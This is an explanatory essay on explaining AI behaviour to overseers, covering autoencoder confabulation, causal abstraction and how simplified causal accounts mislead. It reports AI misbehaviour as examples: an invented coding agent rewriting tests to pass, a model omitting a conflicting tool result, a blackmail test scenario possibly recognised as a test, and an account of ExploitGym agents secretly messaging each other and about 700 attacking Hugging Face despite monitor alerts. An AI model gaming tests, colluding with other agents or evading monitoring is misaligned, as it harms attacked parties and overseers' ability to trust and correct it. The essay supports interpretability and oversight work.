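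Anthropic says the tool's most important limitation is that its descriptions can be wrong. Invented details about the text are easy to catch by checking it, but invented claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Claims that recur at neighbouring word positions are more likely to be true, but the researchers established this only for claims about the text.

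### How many claims the text supports

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) measured confabulation in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. An AI judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the original model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

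One text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell. Someone who read only the description would correctly gather that the text revealed a person's real name, but would get the name wrong.

Descriptions can be mostly unsupported and still informative. Given only a description, another AI model picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. It also answered questions about the text's properties, such as topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

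Lek and colleagues then trained autoencoders for three open models with the original method. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that this share stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. The difference may come from the models or from how each team judged claims, but neither team saw the share fall as reconstruction improved.

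### Why the reward allows false claims

The reward depends only on how well the description helps the reconstructor, and a false claim can help. In the two-number example, suppose the description that earned −0.4 included an invented name, while the one that earned −0.8 was true but vague. Training would favour the description with the invented name, because a wrong name of the right kind may bring the guess closer than no name. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim damaged reconstruction most on average, but losing a false claim related to the text did more damage than losing an unrelated false claim.

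A description can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result from Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

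A true statement can also earn no reward, as Lek and colleagues show with an example. An activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description truthfully calls it "horizontal", which rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess. If it guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess would give errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four directions, which also average 2, so the description earns nothing.

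In general, the reconstructor's lowest possible average error is 2 − 2|*μ*|, where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions, so *μ* is zero with or without the word "horizontal".

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, and rewards the description for helping to remove the noise. If the blurred arrow points halfway between right and up, the description "horizontal" rules out "up", so the reconstructor can choose "right" and the true description now earns a reward. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

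| Model | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Retrained with the original reward | Trained with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81% | 73% |

The new descriptions were about as informative as the old ones, with small gains on some tasks and small losses on others. Most of their claims still had no support in the text. Like the old reward, the new one doesn't depend on whether the text supports a claim, so it can still favour an invented one. The example with four directions explains why some true information went unrewarded, but not why false claims became less common. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between their training setups may have contributed to the improvement.

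### True of the text, true of the model

The judge compared claims only with the text, so the figure of over 75% does not measure how often claims about the model are wrong. A claim that the text does not support can still be right about the model. For example, before an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions had repeatedly presented the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt gave no good reason to think so, and a judge would probably have marked the claim as unsupported. But the model seems to have represented something of the kind, since it then answered in Russian.

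A description can also correctly report that a text is about Korean history even when that fact has no effect on what the model writes next.

Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it could also infer things the activation doesn't contain, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. From traces of a carrot and a rhyme for "grab it", it might infer "rabbit" whether or not the original model had done so. An overseer reading the description can't tell whether the original model had made that inference.

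### From a description to a cause

Even an accurate description of an internal state covers only one point in the model's processing. It doesn't show what produced the represented content or whether that content affected the answer.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception at the word where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier words. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the mismatch, not planning a deception. An explainer who saw only the descriptions at the answer might tell an overseer that the model had planned to deceive the user. Other descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 by itself before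 using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

If the references to deception had come earlier, they still wouldn't have proved a plan. Like the barometer's needle, they could have been a second effect of whatever caused the answer. To test whether a represented idea affects the output, a researcher can use the autoencoder itself to intervene:

1. Edit the relevant claim in the description and leave the rest alone.
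2. Give the original and edited descriptions to the reconstructor, and subtract the first result from the second.
3. Add the difference, suitably scaled, to the model's activation at the same word position, and let the model continue.
4. Repeat with equally strong pushes in random directions, to check that the content of the edit matters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the first three steps on a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time. This is suggestive, but adding a mouse to the activation might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned.

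Another experiment avoids that weakness. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random pushes. The edit only swapped reward for penalty, so the result is better evidence that the represented reward influenced the choice. This is still a toy case, and the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt. The researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

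The same kind of test could help show whether a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, which matters more to overseers. In a simulated scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, and it declined. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the autoencoder produced the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To find out whether this suspicion is why the model declined, a researcher should suppress the representation of a test and count how often the model then resorts to blackmail, using random pushes for comparison. Until she has done so, the report shouldn't claim that the suspicion caused the model to decline.

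| What the researcher has found | What the explainer can write |
|---|---|
| One description mentions a test | "A tool that describes the model's internal state produced one mention of a test. Many of its claims are wrong." |
| Descriptions at several positions mention a test, and another method agrees | "The model probably represented the scenario as a test. We don't know whether this affected its decision." |
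| Suppressing the representation makes blackmail clearly more common, and random pushes don't | "Representing the scenario as a test was one reason the model did not resort to blackmail." |

None of these sentences explains why the model represented the scenario as a test. To find out, the researcher has to edit the scenario and see which details change that representation. In the CHIVE study, tools of this kind did not improve predictions of how a model would respond to an edited prompt, which gives overseers another reason to ask for such experiments.

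As with ablation, an intervention that has no effect doesn't rule out a cause. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its original rhyme when the researchers replaced the activation in the couplet with one rebuilt from the mouse description, even though adding the difference between the two descriptions had often changed the rhyme.

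## Simplifying without inventing or reversing causes

A researcher who has edited prompts, swapped activations and tested descriptions usually knows of more causes than an overseer has time to read about, so she has to leave most of them out. Some omissions only shorten the account, but others lead the reader to believe in a cause that doesn't exist.

Suppose a developer finds that her coding agent rewrites tests mostly on hard tasks, because the code it writes keeps failing them. It also writes longer reasoning on hard tasks, but the length doesn't affect what it does to the tests. She recently added two lines to its instructions. One mentions a score, which makes the agent rewrite tests more often, and the other forbids editing test files, which makes it rewrite them less often. The details and figures are invented.

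| What the writer does | Full graph | What the reader is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a mediator | Hard task → repeated failures → rewritten tests | Hard task → rewritten tests |
| Drops a common cause | Long reasoning ← hard task → rewritten tests | Long reasoning → rewritten tests |
| Merges opposite factors | Mention of a score → rewritten tests ← ban on editing tests | New instructions, with no arrow to rewritten tests |

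If hard tasks cause repeated failures, and those failures lead the agent to rewrite tests, an explanation can leave out the failures and say that hard tasks lead the agent to rewrite tests. This is still true and keeps the causal direction right. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call this marginalisation in *Causal Abstraction*. It removes a factor from the graph and connects that factor's causes directly to its effects. However, the shorter explanation omits a place to intervene. A developer who knew about the repeated failures could let the agent stop after the third one and ask for help.

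Leaving task difficulty out of the explanation does more damage. Suppose the agent attempts 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones. It writes long reasoning on 90 of the hard tasks and 10 of the easy ones, and it rewrites the tests on 60% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, however long its reasoning is. It therefore rewrites the tests in 55 of the 100 runs with long reasoning and 15 of the 100 with short reasoning. A developer who sees only those two figures may well cap the length of the reasoning, but the agent will still rewrite the tests in 70 of the 200 runs.

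The writer or reader adds the false arrow on seeing that two effects of the dropped factor occur together. Marginalisation would not have produced that arrow, because it never connects such effects to each other. Another common cause that is easy to omit is an answer the model settles on before it writes its reasoning. If there is no room to discuss the common cause, the writer can at least mention that there is one: "Long reasoning and rewritten tests often occur together because both are more common on hard tasks."

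Merging the two new instructions hides both of their effects.

| Instructions | Hard tasks on which the agent rewrites tests, out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neither new line | 60 |
| Mention of a score only | 80 |
| Ban on editing tests only | 40 |
| Both new lines | 60 |

"The new instructions made no difference" is true of the two instructions together, but a developer who believes it might delete the ban to save space, and the rate would rise to 80.

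Merging things that have the same effect is harmless and can even improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is less detailed, but it correctly implies that the bird would have pecked at other shades of red.

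Merging events can also make it impossible to tell which caused which. Suppose an agent writes a program, runs the tests and then writes a new version in response to the results. If an explainer calls both versions "the program", the program appears both to cause the test results and to be caused by them. Geiger and colleagues warn that simplifying a causal graph often creates such loops even when the original had none. The explainer can avoid the loop here by writing "first version" and "second version".

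### Checking a simple model by swapping

So far the full graph was known, and the only question was what to leave out. With a real network, researchers often start from a simple causal model that they have guessed, and need to find out whether the network works that way. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. To test a simple model, researchers need three things:

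- An alignment matches each factor in the simple model to its own group of neurons in the network and specifies which activations count as which value. It ignores any neurons left over.
- An interchange intervention is activation patching with a matching change to the simple model. Researchers patch one group's activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. They make the corresponding replacement in the simple model and compare the two outputs.
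- Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the outputs agree.

The simple model predicts exactly what the network should output after each swap, so the prediction can fail.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The simple model adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. Suppose the network stores the sum of the first two at a particular location. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the simple model, replacing the base's first sum with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 when the value at that location is replaced with the one from the source input, the two agree.

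That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the location actually holds the sum of the last two numbers. The swap then brings in 5 + 6 = 11, the network adds the 1 from the base, and the output is again 12. Because each source number is exactly 3 more than the matching base number, the output is 12 whichever pair the network adds first. A source of (4, 6, 8) would give a different output for each pair.

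| What the location really holds | Output after swapping from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swapping from (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| First number plus second | 12 | 13 |
| First number plus third | 12 | 14 |
| Second number plus third | 12 | 15 |
| All three added together | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The simple model predicts 13 for the second swap. An output of 15 would refute it, at least for this alignment, even though the network adds correctly on every ordinary input.

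One swap can give a matching result by chance, so researchers try many. With three numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ways to choose a base and a source. If the location held the sum of the last two numbers, the simple model would agree with the network in only 6.7% of those cases. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) sets up this comparison for GPT-2 small, an early language model. It uses a separate simple model for the sum of each pair of numbers, another for when nothing has been added yet, and another for when all three have been added. A network may match different simple models at different layers as its calculation proceeds.

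Correct answers alone don't show that a network works like the simple model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is right on all four of its possible inputs. Those inputs form 16 pairs of base and source, and the simple model has two factors to swap in each pair, for a total of 32 swaps. The network and the simple model disagree on 6 of them, so the network's accuracy on the swaps is 81.25%.

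*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) acknowledges that perfect accuracy is unlikely on complex tasks. An explainer who reports 90% accuracy should therefore check which swaps failed. The simple model may be good enough if the failures are scattered. But if they all involve one kind of input, the model is wrong about that kind, and an overseer who deals with those inputs needs to know.

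### Many simple models, one network

Even if a simple model passes the test perfectly, competing models may pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such models in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could work this out by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

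The researchers tried two candidate procedures on the XOR network and found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, some for each procedure. They also worked in the other direction and looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each.

Of many small networks trained on simple logical tasks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. The typical number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the researchers widened the networks' inner layers from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't remove the problem.

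These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. There was no sign of it disappearing in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that each did those layers' job.

### An alignment that learns the task itself

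Real networks often spread one quantity over many neurons. Researchers therefore usually rotate the activations onto new axes before swapping them, so that the quantity may line up with just a few axes. Because a rotation is linear, it can do little more than find information that is already laid out simply. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a limit, any procedure that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. They rely on a few assumptions, which they consider mostly reasonable for language models. The main ones are that each layer's activations retain all the information in the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.

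Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". A simple model of this task first works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other one. To align the simple model with the language model, the researchers trained a second neural network to make the swaps come out right. This alignment reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

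An untrained model can't work out who received the mango, so the alignment must have done it. The activation still contains the whole sentence in scrambled form, and a flexible alignment can unscramble it, find the right name and write back an activation that makes the model output that name. An overseer who heard only "the simple model agrees with the network on 100% of swaps" would have learned nothing about the network, because the agreement came from the alignment.

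### Restricting the alignment and changing the names

One reply is to allow only linear alignments. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear alignments came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's ability. The researchers find this intuitively reassuring but say they can't justify it formally. Linear alignments also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned a little of the task themselves.

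The restriction would also miss anything a network stores non-linearly. Small networks sometimes do this, but according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal factor stored that way in a large pretrained language model. That may reflect how language models work, or only that most researchers have looked with linear tools.

Linear alignments can go wrong too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link causally unrelated features into something that imitates the factor the researcher hoped to find. In one grammatical task, an alignment made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The stricter rotations were less prone to this but failed to find meaningful features on tasks that needed more flexibility.

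A second reply is to test on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment did very well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low on sentences with names that weren't in its training set. A test set therefore has to differ from the training set in a way that matters. Researchers can also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the simple model passes there too, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced.

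Neither reply guarantees that only one simple model will survive. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if people need explanations only for prediction and control. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An overseer can likewise accept several simple models as long as they predict the same effects for the changes she might make. If one implies that removing a line from the prompt will stop the behaviour and another implies that it won't, she needs to test this by removing the line.

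Choosing the simplest explanation won't settle such a disagreement. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more component.

### Useful falsehoods

Writers also simplify by saying things that are strictly false. "The tool takes 16 points off for a two-year career break" may be a good summary even if the amount varies a little between applications. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealisation. A physics teacher uses one when she ignores air resistance when calculating how long a stone takes to fall.

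The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that idealised explanations of AI models can give people real understanding, as idealised models do in science. Ignoring air resistance, for example, lets students see the effect of gravity. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, borrow Fleisher's description of an explanation as a model of a model. They report that philosophers disagree about what idealisations are but agree that accuracy is not the only measure of their value.

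The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use inherently interpretable ones. An explanation simpler than its model has to be wrong about the model somewhere, and the person relying on it often can't tell where. An interpretable model is simple enough to understand directly, so it doesn't need a second, simpler model to explain it.

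Ignoring air resistance barely changes a prediction of how a stone falls, but it makes the prediction badly wrong for a feather. Physicists can simplify safely because they know which cases their simplification gets wrong. People who explain large neural networks often don't know this, which supports Rudin's caution. But nobody seems to have built an inherently interpretable model that can do the general work of a large language model, so most overseers of such systems can't follow her advice without giving up the system.

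An interpretable model can also omit causes. The recruitment formula with fixed points for experience and career breaks is easy to read, but it doesn't show that a break also reduces an applicant's years of experience.

Oh and Jin warn that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a highly accurate model describes only the model and can't show that the world works the same way. If a tool marks candidates down for career breaks, an explainer can report that it does so, but she has no grounds to add that people who take breaks do the job worse.

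### Keeping the evidence beside the claim

A simple statement does less harm if the reader, or someone they trust, can check the evidence for it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes splitting each explanation into a claim in words its audience understands and the evidence for that claim, which can be as technical as necessary. Its example is the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart. A patient can understand this without reading the clinical trials, which a pharmacologist can still check in full technical detail.

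For the applicant whose stated fault was never having led a team, the recruiter's version might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool scored this application below the cut-off mainly because of the career break. |
| Evidence | The application scored below 60 in 90 runs out of 100. When we filled the break with ordinary work, it did so in 12 out of 100. |
| Limits | The edit also added two years of experience. We have not separated that effect from the effect of the break itself. |

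The row for limits is an addition to their scheme. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give a reason for it in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025): an explanation can be faithful under its own assumptions and still mislead a reader who doesn't know them. They want explainers to state which concepts they considered, because a concept missing from the list can't be identified as a cause. Their own method also assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the listed concepts.

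Merry and colleagues also require a separate claim, with its own evidence, about how the parts of a model combine. Suppose a model of heart disease works out a risk of 2 from a patient's age and 3 from her blood pressure. Treatment that lowers the blood pressure figure to 1 reduces the total from 5 to 3 if the model adds the figures, but from 6 to 2 if it multiplies them. A doctor who knows only what each part does can't predict the benefit. The two lines in the coding agent's instructions also need a claim about how they combine, because describing each line separately wouldn't reveal that they cancel each other out.

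Some researchers call a model inherently explainable if somebody can supply verified claims for every part and every combination of parts. They supplied such claims for PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that doctors use in New Zealand. They don't say that a model which fails this criterion is impossible to explain.

The proposal counts a claim as verifiable if it can be checked in a way the intended audience accepts as adequate. This gives the audience too much power, because an overseer who accepts a model's own account of itself as adequate evidence would make almost any claim verifiable. The audience should choose the language of the claim, but the strength of the evidence has to depend on what could show the claim to be false.

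### A check for each omission

Before leaving something out, the writer can ask whether the omission would change the reader's answer to any what-if question her decision depends on.

1. List the actions the overseer could take.
2. For each action, ask what would happen to the behaviour if she took it.
3. Answer from the full graph, as far as anyone knows it.
4. Answer again from the shortened account alone.
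5. Wherever the answers differ, restore what is missing.

For the coding agent, the check gives these results.

| What the account omits | The overseer's what-if question | Answer from the full graph | Answer from the short account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated failures | What if I give the agent only easy tasks? | It rewrites tests less often | The same |
| Repeated failures | What if it can ask for help after three failures? | It probably rewrites tests less often | No answer |
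| Difficulty of the task | What if I cap the length of its reasoning? | No change | It rewrites tests less often |
| The separate effects of the two instructions | What if I delete the ban on editing tests? | It rewrites tests more often | No change |

Whether an omission is acceptable depends on the reader. An official who can only allow or forbid the agent doesn't need to know about the repeated failures, but a developer who could give the agent a way to ask for help needs to know about them. Omitting the difficulty and merging the instructions each give the overseer a wrong answer, which is worse than no answer because the overseer then has no reason to look further.

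Sometimes the writer can't fill in the column for the full graph because two simple models have passed every test but give different answers. She should then either run an experiment that distinguishes between them or tell the overseer that nobody yet knows what the change would do.

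## Putting the account in order for its reader

After choosing which causes to keep, a writer has to decide which to mention first. For the coding agent that rewrites tests after repeated failures on hard tasks, she can choose from at least four orders, each of which suits a different overseer and can mislead in a different way.

### Four orders of telling

The obvious order is by time, and an auditor reconstructing an incident needs this order to see when somebody could have stepped in. But it makes every event look like a step towards the next. In "The agent received a hard task, wrote long reasoning, failed the tests three times and rewrote them", the long reasoning looks like part of the chain, even though it had no effect on the tests.

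A developer usually starts with something that has gone wrong, so it helps her if the account begins with the outcome and works back: "The agent rewrote the tests. It had failed them three times, and before that it had received a hard task." If the writer drops the first "had" and says "It failed them three times", a reader could easily think that the agent failed its own new tests. A developer in a hurry may also stop at the first cause she reads and miss that the task was hard.

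A writer addressing an operator might begin with a change the operator can make: "If the agent can ask for help after three failures, it will probably rewrite fewer tests." Some operators need nothing more. Others will conclude that the agent rewrote tests because it couldn't ask for help, and look no further. But a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

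The last order goes from conclusion to evidence: "Repeated failures lead the agent to rewrite tests. When we gave it tasks it could pass at once, it rewrote far fewer." This suits an official who may read only the first line, or an auditor who wants to check the claim. But readers can confuse a cause with the evidence for it, since English uses "because" for both. In "The pipe froze because the heating failed", the word introduces a cause, while in "The heating must have failed, because the pipe froze", it introduces evidence. A careless reader may take the second sentence to mean that the frozen pipe made the heating fail.

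*Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) treats the choice of whether to put the claim or the evidence first as a rhetorical strategy that the writer, or even an AI agent, could fit to the audience. In its hypothetical example, a journalist reports that coffee may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. The public reads that compounds in coffee may improve how the body uses insulin, healthcare professionals get the size of the effect, and researchers get the study's method. This seems reasonable as long as all three versions keep the "may". The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments.

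Readers may mistake the order of events in an account for cause and effect. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) cite research in which accounts told in time order helped readers imagine a process and influenced what they believed. One of the works they cite, a 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, found that narratives affect people's beliefs and intentions. These findings don't show that order alone makes readers infer a cause, because stories also differ from other texts in their characters and details. But a writer can state what caused what in a few words, so there is little reason to leave readers to guess.

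### Rules for any order

These working rules should keep the causes the right way round, whichever order the writer chooses:

1. Before writing any prose, list the causal claims that the evidence supports, with the direction of each.
2. Check every "because", "so" and "led to" in the draft against the list. Where "because" gives a reason for believing something, write "we know this from" instead.
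3. When the account runs backwards in time, mark what came earlier with words such as "had already" or "before that".
4. Keep a system's purpose apart from the cause of its behaviour. "The agent rewrote the tests to get a high score" still needs a sentence on whether its instructions or its training brought this about.
5. Say what nobody has tested, because readers may take silence about a factor to mean that it played no part.

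### Two texts from one list of facts

Deng and colleagues built a program, CoNS-Explorer, that also starts from a list of causal claims. It takes a causal graph that researchers have already reviewed and produces either a direct text, which states the causal relations plainly, or a story with fictional characters. It works in six steps:

1. The program checks that the graph contains no loops and that its factors have valid units and values.
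2. It carries out a fixed intervention, such as raising private tutoring from 5.23 to 10 hours a week, and updates only the factors that the graph places downstream.
3. It writes the causal relations, their directions, the values before and after, the factors that didn't change and the limits of the model into a shared "fact ledger".
4. It generates the direct text or the story from this ledger.
5. Fixed rules check the text for wrong names, numbers and directions, for missing facts, and for causal claims that the ledger doesn't support.
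6. Researchers check that the story reads naturally and doesn't present its fictional setting as a guarantee about the real world.

The story may add only characters, settings, goals and a passage of time. Its events also have to follow the arrows of the graph, so a reader who assumes that earlier events caused later ones should usually be right. But the program doesn't identify causes itself, so if the graph it received had a wrong arrow, both texts would repeat the mistake.

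On 2 September 2026, 240 people read about two subjects, half of them in direct texts and half in stories, and answered six multiple-choice questions about causes. The subjects were education and monetary policy, not AI models. Everyone also saw the causal graphs, so the results may not carry over to an overseer who has only a written account.

Readers of the direct texts answered 87.9% of the questions correctly, and readers of the stories answered 91.5% correctly. Deng and colleagues compare the groups by an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They are about 7.3 for the direct texts and 10.8 for the stories. Dividing the second by the first gives a raw odds ratio of about 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference.

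The main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between participants, gave an odds ratio of 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 7.10. This shows no clear difference, since the stories could have made readers much better or much worse. A secondary analysis, which estimated the average effect across the whole group, gave 1.89, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. This narrowly favours the stories, but the researchers had chosen the main analysis as their confirmatory test and say the secondary one doesn't replace it. The questions were also too easy to separate the groups well, as 77% of participants got all six right.

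The stories seemed to help most with questions about mediators. For example, someone who wants to know the total effect of tutoring on test scores shouldn't hold sleep fixed if tutoring affects scores partly through sleep. In the secondary analysis, people who read the stories did about 9 points better on mediator questions, but there were only two such questions. Their advantage was smaller on questions about common causes, the kind people get wrong when they think a falling barometer causes a storm. They also felt more present in the scene, but they didn't trust what they read any more than the other readers did.

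In a further study, 24 people with little or no training in causal inference were free to use an interactive graph, a direct text and a story. The topics were education, rice growing and supply chains. All 24 used the graph or its values to orient themselves, and 20 used the direct text to check details such as whether an arrow stood for an increase or a decrease. The stories were more useful when the topic was unfamiliar. One participant didn't understand how the leaf area of rice was related to lodging, which is when the stalks fall over, until they read the story's description of it as a process. The same participant complained that the story contained unnecessary context, and seven of the 24 found the characters or plot distracting.

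When the researchers asked participants to describe an ideal AI explanation, 21 of the 24 participants preferred one that came in layers or on demand, often with a graph or a short conclusion first. These are only stated preferences, but they suggest that an overseer should get a short, plain statement of what caused what, with any story optional.

### One finding for three overseers

The finding about `randomNum` can go through the same process by hand. Imagine a company that uses Gemma to explain old code to new programmers. A developer maintains the tool, an operations manager sets the rules for using it, and an auditor decides how far the company may rely on it. The writer begins with her list:

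- The names `max` and `min` together make Gemma misstate the range of numbers that the function returns.
- Changing either name removes most of the effect, and changing both to `a` and `b` removes nearly all of it.
- The names `upper` and `lower` still produce the mistake more than half the time.
- A request to look for bugs makes the mistake about half as common.
- Leaving out the rest of the script makes no clear difference.
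- The experiments did not test what in Gemma's training lies behind this, or whether retraining would help.

The developer's version starts from the mistake and works back:

> Gemma misstated the range of `randomNum` in 26 of 30 responses. The trigger was in the code, where the function's two parameters are named `max` and `min` but don't act as limits. When we renamed them `a` and `b`, only 1 response in 30 was wrong. Changing just one name worked nearly as well, but with `upper` and `lower`, Gemma still gave a wrong range more than half the time. Leaving out the rest of the script made no clear difference, and asking Gemma to look for bugs about halved the mistakes. We haven't tested what in Gemma's training led to this, so we can't say whether retraining would help.

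The operations manager's version starts with what he can change:

> Renaming `max` or `min` in `randomNum` before asking Gemma about the function prevents most of its mistakes about the range, which those names trigger. Renaming both, to `a` and `b`, prevents nearly all of them. `upper` and `lower` are poor replacements, because Gemma still gives a wrong range more than half the time. If nobody can change the code, asking Gemma to look for bugs about halves the mistakes. Leaving out the rest of the script makes no clear difference. We haven't tested whether retraining Gemma would help.

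The auditor's version goes from the conclusion to the evidence:

> The names `max` and `min` are the main trigger of Gemma's mistakes about the range of `randomNum`. Gemma gave a wrong range in 87% of responses with those names and in 3% with `a` and `b`. Changing only one name lowered the rate to 17% or less, while using `upper` and `lower` gave 57%. Asking Gemma to look for bugs lowered the rate from 87% to 43%. Leaving out the rest of the script gave 93%, which could differ from 87% by chance. Each figure comes from 30 responses. The experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't show what in Gemma's training caused the mistakes or whether retraining would help.

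Now suppose that somebody who hasn't made a list writes a fourth version:

> Gemma first worked out what `randomNum` returns, but it made an arithmetic error and got too narrow a range. The result looked like a range from a minimum to a maximum, so Gemma took the names `max` and `min` as confirmation and didn't check its calculation. More training in arithmetic should fix this.

This account is the shortest of the four and probably the most pleasant to read. It follows time order and mentions the names, but it presents the wrong range as the reason Gemma relies on them. The experiments showed that the names lead to the wrong range. The difference becomes clear when the reader asks what would happen if somebody changed something.

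| What if we … | Developer's, manager's and auditor's versions | Fourth version |
|---|---|---|
| change both names to `a` and `b`? | The mistake nearly disappears | The arithmetic still goes wrong |
| change only one of the names? | The mistake becomes uncommon | The arithmetic still goes wrong |
| use `upper` and `lower`? | Gemma is still wrong more than half the time | The arithmetic still goes wrong |
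| leave out the rest of the script? | No clear difference | No answer |
| ask Gemma to look for bugs? | The mistake becomes about half as common | It probably becomes less common |
| retrain Gemma? | Not tested | Training in arithmetic cures it |

The three correct versions match on every row, though they start in different places and only the auditor gets all the figures. The fourth has the first two rows wrong, and its proposal is to train Gemma further in arithmetic it can already do.

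The request to look for bugs is a misleading test, because the fourth version also predicts that it will help. A manager who tried only that would see the mistakes fall by half and wrongly think he had confirmed the explanation. He needs to try a change for which the versions predict different results, such as renaming a parameter, which takes a minute.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

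In August 2026, OpenAI and METR each published a report trying to explain why the Hugging Face incident happened. OpenAI's agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report opens with a summary and then describes events mostly in the order they happened, from the agents' unexpected use of a shared service in May to the company's response in July. It then gives lessons for security and alignment, which contain most of its explanation of the agents' behaviour, followed by OpenAI's planned changes. METR puts its main conclusions first, describes its data and their limitations, and then answers seven questions, one of them about the sequence of events.

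The order OpenAI uses makes it easy to see when people could have intervened. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with missed signs of this kind. These signs help explain why nobody stopped the agents in time, but a reader who sees them first might wrongly think they also explain why the agents tried to get into Hugging Face.

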